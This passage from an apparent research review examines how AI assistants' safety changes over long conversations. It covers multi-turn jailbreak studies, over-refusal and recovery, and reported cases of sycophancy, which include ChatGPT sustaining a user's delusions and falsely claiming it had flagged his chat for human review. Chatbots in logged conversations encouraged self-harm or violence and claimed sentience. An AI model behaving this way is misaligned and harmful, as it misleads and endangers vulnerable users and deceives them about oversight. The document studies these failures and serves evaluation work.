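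The experiment has the alone condition but no neutral or packed condition. It also has something close to escalation, since the user persists but doesn't necessarily ask for anything worse. Salmani and Lewis point out that the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own replies all increase together, so they attribute the decline to sustained persistence and not to length alone. Their 15,000 long conversations give precise rates for two requests but can't show how common such declines are across harmful requests in general.

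### One aim spread over several turns

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 harmful requests, each paired with an image, and had language models write dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns around each one. They then tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Turns | Unsafe replies, mean of 17 models | Safest model | Least safe model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
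| 1 | 19% | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 47% |
| 4 | 44% | 30% | 54% |
| 6 | 45% | 35% | 51% |
| 8 | 49% | 42% | 57% |

Nearly half of the rise came between one and two turns. The mean barely changed between four and six turns, and five models became slightly safer. This pattern would be surprising if length itself caused the rise. The researchers also built known ways of getting around a model's rules into the dialogues, so the dialogues differ from the single requests in content as well as length. The jump at two turns is probably due more to that difference in content than to the extra turn.

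The assistant's earlier replies in each dialogue were also scripted, and Zhu and colleagues removed its refusals. The failure rates may therefore be higher than they would be in live conversations, as with prefill tests built on an older model's mistakes. Some failures were also fairly mild. The grading rules count financial advice as unsafe unless the reply states that it isn't professional advice, and every model failed more than 65% of the time on that subject.

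Results for individual requests were erratic. A request could get an unsafe answer in the two-turn and eight-turn dialogues but a safe one at four and six turns. A tester who tried a request at only one length could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compares stating a whole harmful aim in one message with pursuing the same aim over a conversation. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user follows a plan of about four steps and bases each message on the assistant's previous replies. On 132 malicious scenarios, the harm score rose from 9.85% in the single-turn version to 86.36% in the multi-turn version for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B, and from 0% to 14.39% (19 scenarios) for GPT-5-mini.

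The single request states the aim but leaves out the separate steps. Stating the aim makes the harm obvious, whereas each step may look acceptable by itself. The comparison therefore mixes two effects, the number of turns and how openly the user reveals the purpose. A tester could separate these effects with a packed condition, which puts all the steps into one message. If the model then failed as often as in the conversation, spreading the steps over several turns would make no difference.

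The choice of scenarios also widened the gap. Guo and colleagues kept only harmful aims that break down naturally into at least three stages, and rewrote or discarded the rest. This is sensible for studying how a model's help can accumulate, but the gap would probably be smaller for harmful requests that need only one answer.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* offers the least controlled comparison, because its 715 single requests and 100 four-turn conversations are entirely different items. The researchers say that the difference in average scores doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. Still, the paper ranks the same 13 models in both formats, and the two rankings only partly agree (a correlation of 0.73). InternLM2.5-20B, for example, ranked first on single requests but third on conversations.

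Results also varied greatly among the four-turn conversations. When the user first built a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or confidentiality, 70% of conversations across all models got a negative score, meaning that the model had made the risk worse. GLM-4-32B, which had the best overall score on conversations, failed six of these ten. Across all models, about 62% got a negative score when a later message referred back to something risky without repeating it. Since all these conversations had four turns, the differences must come from their content. The figures are rough because each type had only ten conversations and the automatic grader was stricter than a human. The two disagreed on 40 of 150 items, and the grader gave the lower score on 38 of them.

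### The same messages in one piece

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) directly tests turn structure with users who mean no harm. In one example, someone prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks about making a cold tomato dish on it, without having said that the board was clean. To answer safely, the assistant has to remember that the board was used for raw chicken. The test has 195 such conversations, each with three or four user messages, most of them accompanied by images.

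The researchers gave 16 models the messages one at a time, then sent all the messages and images in a single request, in the original order. This matches the comparison between escalation and packed, except that the risk comes from the situation rather than the user's intentions. Packing lowered the share of cases handled safely by an average of 1.2 points. Ten models changed by less than 3 points, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and two Gemini models gained 5 to 7 points, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two MiMo models lost 9 to 11.

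| Model | Safe, messages sent one at a time | Change when packed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7% | +0.2 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.5% | −2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.8% | +6.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0% | +1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.0% | −9.4 points |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30.6% | −10.8 points |

If dividing information between turns were the main obstacle, packing should have helped nearly every model, especially since a packed request gets only one reply and a conversation fails if any of its replies is unsafe. Deng and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced the images with written descriptions, which improved the results of 14 of the 16 models, one of them by 30.6 points. Many models were apparently failing to recognize the warning sign in the images.

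The experiment covers only three or four turns, so it can't show what happens after fifty. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded all the replies, including its own, which makes its narrow lead over GPT-6 Sol hard to trust. The researchers did check the grading against human judgments on 300 conversations.

Earlier tests of ability also compared content spread over several turns with the same content packed into one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 tasks, such as writing code and solving word problems, and cut each instruction into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 90% with the full instruction and 65% with the pieces. The relative losses averaged 39%. When the researchers listed the same pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original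 performance, so cutting up the instructions had removed little information.

Two smaller experiments in the same study are more informative about length. In one, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models already did worse with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference to their reliability. In the other, the simulated user revealed the pieces as before and then repeated all of them in a final message.

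| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pieces in one message, nothing before it | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| All pieces repeated at the end of a conversation | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| One piece at a time, no final repetition | 59.1% | 50.4% |

The last message contains the same information in the first two rows, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower when the earlier conversation was included. This is the clearest evidence in this section that earlier turns can make a reply worse even when the final message contains everything the model needs. But the comparison measures whether answers are correct, and a model that does worse on a coding task in a multi-turn conversation won't necessarily become less safe.

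The models that Laban and Hayashi tested are now several generations old, and later work provides little support for their results. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes a small demonstration in which a model extracted data from scientific papers less accurately over a four-turn exchange than with one detailed prompt. More recent results from Deng and colleagues, covering 16 models, suggest that a large penalty for receiving information in pieces doesn't carry over to everyday safety, at least in short conversations.

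### Neutral talk before the request

The neutral condition is the rarest, although it comes closest to isolating the effect of length. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used it as a control in a persuasion experiment. Nine commercial models received 60 requests for a critical opinion about a class of institutions, both directly and after a neutral factual question on the same subject. Each model answered every request ten times in each condition.

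All nine models answered less often after the neutral question, with a pooled drop of 17.8 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer rate fell from 58.8% to 41.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. One harmless exchange therefore made the models refuse more often, the opposite of the effect OpenAI warned about.

Most people would consider the requests acceptable, so many of the additional refusals were probably over-refusals, and the result doesn't mean that small talk makes assistants safer. The neutral question may also have set a factual tone in which an opinion seemed out of place. Jordan notes that the experiment lacks a harmless opening question on an unrelated subject, which would help to test this. The experiment also added only one turn, so its results can't be assumed to hold for an hour-long conversation.

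Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (*Is Length Really A Liability?*, 2026) varied the length much more. They asked three small open-weight models 999 yes-or-no factual questions, either alone or as the last turn of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". The earlier turns were one of four kinds: procedural confirmations with no real content, talk about related subjects, talk containing ambiguous invented terms, or talk that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

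The procedural lead-in comes closest to isolating the effect of length, and with it all three models became more accurate as the conversations grew. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at first, but the effect had become positive by 21 turns. With the misleading lead-in, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate as conversations grew and less likely to answer that it didn't know. Phi-4-mini became slightly more accurate and expressed uncertainty more often, while DeepSeek-7B's accuracy didn't clearly change.

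So the same number of turns helped or hurt depending on their content and the model. Neergaard and colleagues argue that earlier work, including that of Laban and Hayashi, hadn't separated the effects of length from those of unclear instructions. Their experiment separates them for factual questions, but only with small models, and answering factual questions correctly is a different skill from declining dangerous requests.

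Evidence from much longer inputs is mixed too. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, on inputs padded with extra text. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably and rose significantly for some models. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. If so, a higher refusal rate in a long conversation could reflect confusion rather than greater safety.

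### Recovering from a mistaken refusal

A model can also fail by continuing to refuse after the user has explained a legitimate purpose. Single-turn tests of over-refusal can't detect this, because they score a model that corrects itself at the second turn the same as one that never does.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and then explains that it is for a marketing course. For each request, the researchers prepared a checklist of information that would serve the innocent purpose, averaging 18 items. They then measured how much of it the models supplied in four conditions.

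| Condition | Range over 14 models | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 10.5–37.6% | 31.4% | 10.5% |
| Request and purpose in one message | 25.2–72.1% | 63.2% | 25.2% |
| Conversation in which the user explains the purpose | 37.0–75.2% | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Conversation in which the user doesn't explain it | 15.3–49.6% | 42.8% | 15.3% |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the full comparison. It tests the request alone, a single message that includes the relevant information, and conversations with and without that information. Stating the purpose in one message roughly doubled the useful information GPT-5.4 gave, so its first answers were limited by how it interpreted the request, not by what it knew. A conversation without an explanation helped much less than a conversation that included one.

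Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more items in a conversation with explanations than in reply to the packed message. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accumulated context can work better than stating the purpose at the start. That may be true, but the comparison favours conversations, because an item counted if any reply included it, and conversations averaged four replies while the packed message got one. For GPT-5.4, the advantage was only 2.2 points, which a longer single answer might have erased.

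Replies to users who gave a reason for their request scored 16.4 points above the model's average on the checklist. Replies to users who objected to the refusal or reworded the request scored 7.1 points below average and were no less harmful. Replies to brief acknowledgements such as "I see" scored lowest, which is unsurprising because such messages don't ask for anything.

The additional help came with more harmful replies. For every model, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply was higher than the share of harmful first replies, with gaps ranging from 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Both of these models had become considerably more helpful, so a model can accept explanations without a large rise in harmful replies. Every explanation in the test is honest, but an assistant in real use will hear the same reasons from people who are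 lying.

A firm refusal at the start gave little protection later. In the conversations with explanations, the worst reply scored an average of 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point harm scale, whether the model's first answer gave none of the useful information or most of it. The harmfulness of the first reply did help predict how harmful the worst one would be, but a bare refusal did not predict a less harmful worst reply than a partial answer did.

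### Do several turns only mean several attempts?

A ten-turn conversation will look more dangerous than a single attempt even if its earlier turns have no effect on the model, because each reply is another chance for the model to fail. Sending the request in ten new chats would give the user just as many chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises a similar problem for comparisons between attacks, where one attack may have a higher success rate simply because it was allowed more tries (a larger search budget).

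For a fair comparison, a single-turn test should allow as many fresh attempts at each request as the conversation has replies. If a share *r* of single attempts fail, repeating each request *k* times independently will produce at least one failure for at most 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ of requests. The true share will be lower if the failures cluster in a few risky requests.

The conversations in two of the studies lasted about four turns on average, so the table uses *k* = 4.

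| Study and model | Failures with one attempt | Ceiling for four fresh attempts | Failures in conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 34% | 86% |
| Guo and colleagues: Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 3% | 42% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4% | 33% | 65% |
| Zheng and colleagues: GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 16% | 22% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 28% | 12% |

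The objection holds for Claude Haiku 4.5, since repetition alone could explain the whole increase. It could also explain much of the increase for GPT-5.4. For the other three models, the failure rate in conversations was about two to fourteen times the ceiling for repetition alone. The figure for Qwen3-4B is very uncertain because it rests on one failure in 132 single attempts, but even five failures would put the ceiling at only 14%. GPT-5-mini had no failures in single attempts at 132 scenarios, so its true rate is plausibly no higher than about 2.3%. At that rate, the ceiling would be 9%, still below the 14% measured in conversations.

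Repetition alone explains the results of Salmani and Lewis even less well. If each message were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the share of safe replies would have stayed at 85–100% throughout. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) tested the repetition explanation more directly by comparing accumulated history with repeated separate queries on one Llama model, and found that the failures depended on the history.

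These results show that conversations do more than add attempts at the same message. They don't rule out a stronger version of the objection, that an attacker who rewrites a single message after each refusal and sends it in a new chat might do as well as one who keeps a conversation going. None of these experiments compares the two attackers with the same number of tries and the same freedom to adapt. That comparison would help a developer decide whether defences against deliberate misuse need to work within one conversation or across many.

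The objection is much weaker for people who aren't attacking the model. Someone who talks to an assistant about their life for two hours isn't looking for the most efficient way to get a harmful answer. Their risk depends on how many replies they receive and how safe each one is. A harmful reply at the fortieth turn can hurt them whether the model's behavior drifted during the conversation or every reply carried the same small risk.

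## Evidence from emotionally involved conversations

In most of the experiments on conversation length, the user kept pressing for something the model should have refused. People who are distressed, attached to an assistant or deluded usually want comfort, company or agreement, and an assistant can harm them without writing anything its rules forbid.

Suppose someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether touching a door handle has contaminated them. The assistant correctly replies that this is very unlikely. The user feels relieved, then becomes anxious again and asks about the next door handle. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes loops like this one, in which each reassurance brings short-term relief and so rewards the habit of asking. A single-turn grader would pass every reply, because it doesn't see the earlier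 reassurances that make the later ones a mistake.

Agreement and intimacy can build up in the same way. Telling a user once that their idea is important or that they can come back any time is harmless, but someone who reads it two hundred times may conclude that they have made a historic discovery or that the assistant is their closest friend. Warning signs can also be too faint to notice individually. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, note that people at risk of suicide may only hint at it, for example by calling themselves a burden, and that they can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation.

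People make three different claims about long, emotionally involved conversations, and each needs different evidence. To test whether the model behaves worse late in them, a researcher can compare its replies at different points. To test whether they are long because the user is unwell, the researcher would need to know how the user was beforehand. To test whether they made the user worse, the researcher would need some idea of how the user would have fared with different replies.

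### The Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, the Canadian user whose chat with ChatGPT lasted nearly a month, gave the whole transcript to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) puts its length at over a million words. Brooks and ChatGPT together therefore produced more than 30,000 words a day, which would take about two hours to read.

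According to Adler, ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. It also urged him to report his discoveries to the US National Security Agency.

Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore detect at least part of the problem. That doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI saw a warning at the time. To judge how unusual the flags are, one would need to run the same tools on long conversations that ended well.

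The clearest failure came at the end, after Brooks had realised what was happening and wanted to report it. ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. When he doubted this, it said it had triggered a flag manually, and repeated the claim a few hours later. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat.

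This failure doesn't depend on a long conversation. A tester could open a new chat, ask ChatGPT to report something to OpenAI and check the reply against the product's real features. A grader who didn't know those features would probably approve a promise to escalate, because that is what a distressed user hopes to hear.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the episode. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the details it remembered. After he objected, he got general advice about chatbot errors.

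One transcript is enough to prove that ChatGPT could sustain a user's delusion for weeks, but it can't show how often this happens, especially since Brooks's case became known because it was extreme. It also can't show that the chat's length made ChatGPT's replies worse, since Brooks's own messages and beliefs were changing too. A tester could learn more by sending some of his late messages in a new chat, or by using parts of the transcript for prefill tests.

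### Chat logs from 19 people

Brooks later helped researchers find other people with similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

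The logs contain 391,562 user and chatbot messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had only 14 messages, or about seven turns, while the mean was 82. Each person had about 250 conversations on average. Some participants used rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one chat to the next. One repeatedly pasted in a text that the chatbot had written to preserve its own personality.

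To describe the messages, the researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes and narrowed them to 28. Each code applies either to the user's messages or to the chatbot's. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well the codes fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

| What the message contains | Frequency |
| --- | --- |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
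| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said, to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 messages |
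| User expresses violent thoughts about others | 82 messages |

Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both figures need careful interpretation because the category includes summarising what the user said, which good counsellors also do. The researchers were troubled by a frequent combination, in which the chatbot rephrased an idea, told the user that they were unique, and then extended the idea to something with enormous implications.

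Some failures were visible in a single reply. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

The counts are approximate. In a sample of 560 messages, the language model agreed with most human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also checked every message it had coded as suicidal or violent. They rejected 12 of the 81 coded as suicidal and 51 of the 133 coded as violent, which left 69 and 82. They didn't search the other messages for cases the model had missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

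The way the sample was selected limits the study more than coding errors do. Everyone in it had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how many users have such episodes. It also has no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm. The chatbot claimed or implied sentience in all but one of the logs, but without that comparison we can't tell whether this distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones. People who still hold their delusions are also unlikely to volunteer for a study of chatbot harm.

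### Missed warning signs on teenagers' accounts

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, had testers pose as teenagers to check whether Claude missed warning signs. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. The tests ran from January to 25 February 2026, and the resulting *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Claude as moderate risk. Its methodology section doesn't give the number or length of the conversations.

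Claude did well within a single conversation. When a tester wrote that they couldn't find joy in anything, Claude connected this to earlier signs of distress and asked directly about self-harm. But when testers who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts opened a new chat, Claude gave them detailed information about harmful substances, information it had refused to give in the previous chat. Turning on Claude's memory didn't reliably prevent this. As in the painkiller example, the right answer depended on an earlier warning. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply.

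Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested features that OpenAI launched for teenagers' accounts on 18 August 2026, and gave ChatGPT the worst rating, unacceptable risk. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
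| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Contained a question | nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance with 201 prompts. The fall in hotline referrals is probably real, but the launch may not have caused it, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds.

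The near-disappearance of questions shows how hard it is to grade these conversations. In *Claude*, Common Sense Media criticised follow-up questions for prolonging mental-health conversations that should end with a quick referral to real-world care. In its ChatGPT assessment, it criticised the absence of such questions, because asking "Are you safe right now?" helps establish how urgent the situation is. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a grader who only counted questions would have to reward one assistant for what they penalised in the other.

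Testers also held timed conversations to see when ChatGPT would alert a parent. They created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or an hour for two of the characters, and none produced an alert.

An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the results, telling Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that the tests didn't accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. OpenAI said much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, but it stood by its interpretation.

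Only the accounts that met the three-hour requirement are a fair test, and the assessment doesn't include how many there were. If there were five, a system that sends alerts in 45% of such conversations would still have had a 5% chance of sending none. If there were 15, a system that sends alerts in 18% would have had the same chance of sending none.

Two accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts in total. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation also fits these results, since both accounts had plenty of time to finish linking. To decide between the two explanations, testers could use an account that had been linked for weeks but used only to discuss homework.

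OpenAI also said that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the period. If OpenAI meant the total number, the increase could have come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or more of them discussing a crisis, even if the share of replies with a hotline fell. Both companies' results deserve some caution. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) also notes that the tester, Common Sense Media, receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, so it may not be fully independent.

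### Do models behave worse late in these conversations?

In February 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues published a test of nine models with simulated users who were vulnerable but weren't trying to defeat a safeguard. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six intents, such as seeking agreement with a belief, permission for something risky, or closeness to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each model, producing 810 conversations. Its instructions barred direct requests for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime.

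Another model scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including sycophancy, encouraging dependence and overall "concerning behavior". That overall score generally rose as conversations went on, and it rose faster with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The conversations fell into four patterns: the risk stayed low throughout, climbed gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell.

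Replies also depended on the combination of the user's vulnerability and intent. Simulated users with OCD generally received the least concerning replies, except when they sought closeness or help planning something risky. A tester who gave every user the same aim would miss such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk of the nine models and Grok 4 the highest. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, and a model may respond better to its own writing.

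The rising scores are good evidence that conversations with vulnerable users can deteriorate within a few turns, but they don't show how much the model contributed. A simulated user with mania is likely to become more extreme as the conversation goes on, and the study didn't test the late messages without the earlier conversation.

The trend is harder to interpret because some conversations ended before the ten-turn limit, when the simulated user judged that the test had met its aim. If the worst conversations stopped early, the true rise would be steeper than the measured one. It isn't clear how the analysis handled this, because the reported test has 8,060 residual degrees of freedom, more than the 6,367 turns in the data. The conversations also had a median length of only eight turns, so they can't show what happens after weeks of chatting.

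Common Sense Media has reported the same problem in longer chats. In November 2025, it published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. They wrote that "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations resembling teenagers' real use (quoted by Dupré in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*). In later tests of Claude, Common Sense Media found that a warning earlier in the chat made some replies safer. Both findings can be true because an assistant can retain the information that a user is in danger and still become too agreeable over fifty turns.

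### Are the conversations long because the user is unwell?

A user's illness or isolation can lengthen a conversation even if the assistant's behaviour never changes. Someone in a manic episode sleeps less, feels urgency and may write all night. Someone who is isolated may have nobody else to talk to. Long conversations would then contain more distress than short ones, and a researcher who compared the two could wrongly conclude that length caused the distress.

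For each message in their chat logs, Moore and colleagues predicted how many more messages the conversation would have. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message from either side that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued for more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

The analysis controlled for how far through the conversation each message came. A message halfway through a 20-message chat has 10 messages after it, and one halfway through a 200-message chat has 100. With position held constant, having more messages left therefore mostly means the conversation is longer. The result shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, or people who become attached may write more anyway. The researchers suggest that safeguards may weaken in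 long conversations, but this analysis doesn't compare a chatbot's early replies with its late ones.

The researchers had no official diagnoses or mental-health outcomes for the participants, so they couldn't check who had been unwell beforehand. They cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. All of them were already patients, so the review can't show how often chatbots harm people without a known illness.

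The assistant can also prolong a conversation. When a tester on a teenager's account described increasingly significant coincidences, a possible sign of psychosis, ChatGPT ended its reply with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." Common Sense Media also saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours switching between chats saw none. The length of a conversation therefore depends partly on the product, which makes it a poor measure of how unwell the user is.

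### Did the conversation make the user worse?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to find out whether chatbots influence users' delusions or merely repeat them. Their 390,447 messages also came from 19 people, apparently the same ones, so the study doesn't provide independent evidence from new cases. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then used these labels to predict later messages from earlier ones. For a user's message, the model is roughly

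log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂

Here α is the baseline, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's. Each delusional message raises the relevant *z*, and its effect fades at a constant rate. A second equation models the chatbot's messages in the same way.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
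| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted longer. An average influence of 0.38 multiplies the odds that a user's message endorses a delusion by about 1.5. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made it fit the data significantly worse. But with so many messages, even a modest effect would be statistically significant, and the removal changed the overall log-likelihood by only about 1%.

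The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest accumulated influence, at about three times the odds. This suggests that a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep doing so, which bears on the claim that models behave worse late in a conversation. It also fits Anthropic's finding that its models rarely corrected course in older, possibly sycophantic conversations. But per message, the chatbot's self-influence was hardly stronger or longer-lasting than the user's. The accumulated effect was larger mainly because 28.6% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of user messages. Some of the apparent influence may also reflect the topic, since a chat that stays on one delusional theory for fifty messages will produce the same pattern.

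Mehta and colleagues state that prediction doesn't prove causation. Suppose that a user half-jokingly mentions that strangers are sending them signals, the chatbot agrees, and the user then states it as fact. The analysis would attribute that statement to the chatbot's influence, although the user may have been about to say it anyway. The labelling could also create some of the apparent influence. The labelling model was given the three previous messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. For about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional, most human raters judged that the user wasn't endorsing a delusion.

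Even a real effect on what people write wouldn't establish an effect on their health. The labels don't measure how firmly people believed what they wrote or how distressed they were. Brooks's history fits the claim that the conversation made him worse, because his delusions grew during nearly a month of encouragement and he later recognised them as false. But some episodes pass without treatment, and nobody knows what would have happened if ChatGPT had disagreed with him in the first week.

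Mehta and colleagues write that provoking delusions in an experiment would be unethical. A developer could instead run an A/B test when it releases a model that challenges delusions more often, randomly assigning users to the old or new model and comparing how often delusional conversations continue in each group. If they became rarer or shorter with the new model, the difference would have to come from the assistant. To find out whether users were also healthier, the developer would need volunteers from both groups who agreed to see a clinician.

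## Why a model's replies change as a conversation grows

Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations for why a model's replies get worse over a long conversation, and several can apply at once. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, often small ones doing tasks unrelated to safety, so much of it may not carry over to large commercial assistants.

### Consistency with earlier replies

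In a long conversation, much of the text a model continues is its own earlier replies, so one bad reply can lead to others. If the model has praised a user's business plan in ten replies, for example, it is more likely to praise the plan again than to warn that it will fail.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier steps in a long task. With more inserted errors, the model was less accurate at turn 100, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Because the experiment controlled the errors, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced 70–90% of errors in multi-turn tasks to earlier replies. Some of those replies were wrong, while others seemed correct but became misleading when the user added information. As a fix, the paper proposes training the model towards the answer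 it gives when it receives all the information at once.

Another way to test this explanation is to remove the earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations and four models, including GPT-5.2. When they cut each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary, the models' answers were often at least as good as with the full text. In one conversation, a model asked to change the method in some code kept a setting that suited only the old method. Without its previous reply in the input, it wrote the code correctly. The researchers propose a classifier that decides when to leave out earlier replies.

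They measured the quality of answers but not their safety, and some ways of shortening the input could be dangerous. Keeping only the last exchange often preserved quality, but in the painkiller example it would delete the user's message about despair.

Prefill scores suggest that consistency with earlier replies also affects safety, more in some subjects than in others. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely corrected course in older conversations that may have been sycophantic, but it usually replied appropriately in those about suicide and self-harm. A direct test would be to replace the bad replies in a conversation with good ones and leave the user's messages unchanged. If the next reply were just as bad, consistency wouldn't be the cause.

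### Early instructions lose influence

In a language model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token (a piece of text) affects the next one. Each of the network's many attention heads assigns weights that add up to 1, so old and new text share a fixed total. If the weights were equal, a system prompt of *s* tokens followed by *L* tokens of conversation would get *s*/(*s* + *L*) of that total. For a 500-token prompt, that is 50% after 500 tokens of conversation and 5% after 9,500.

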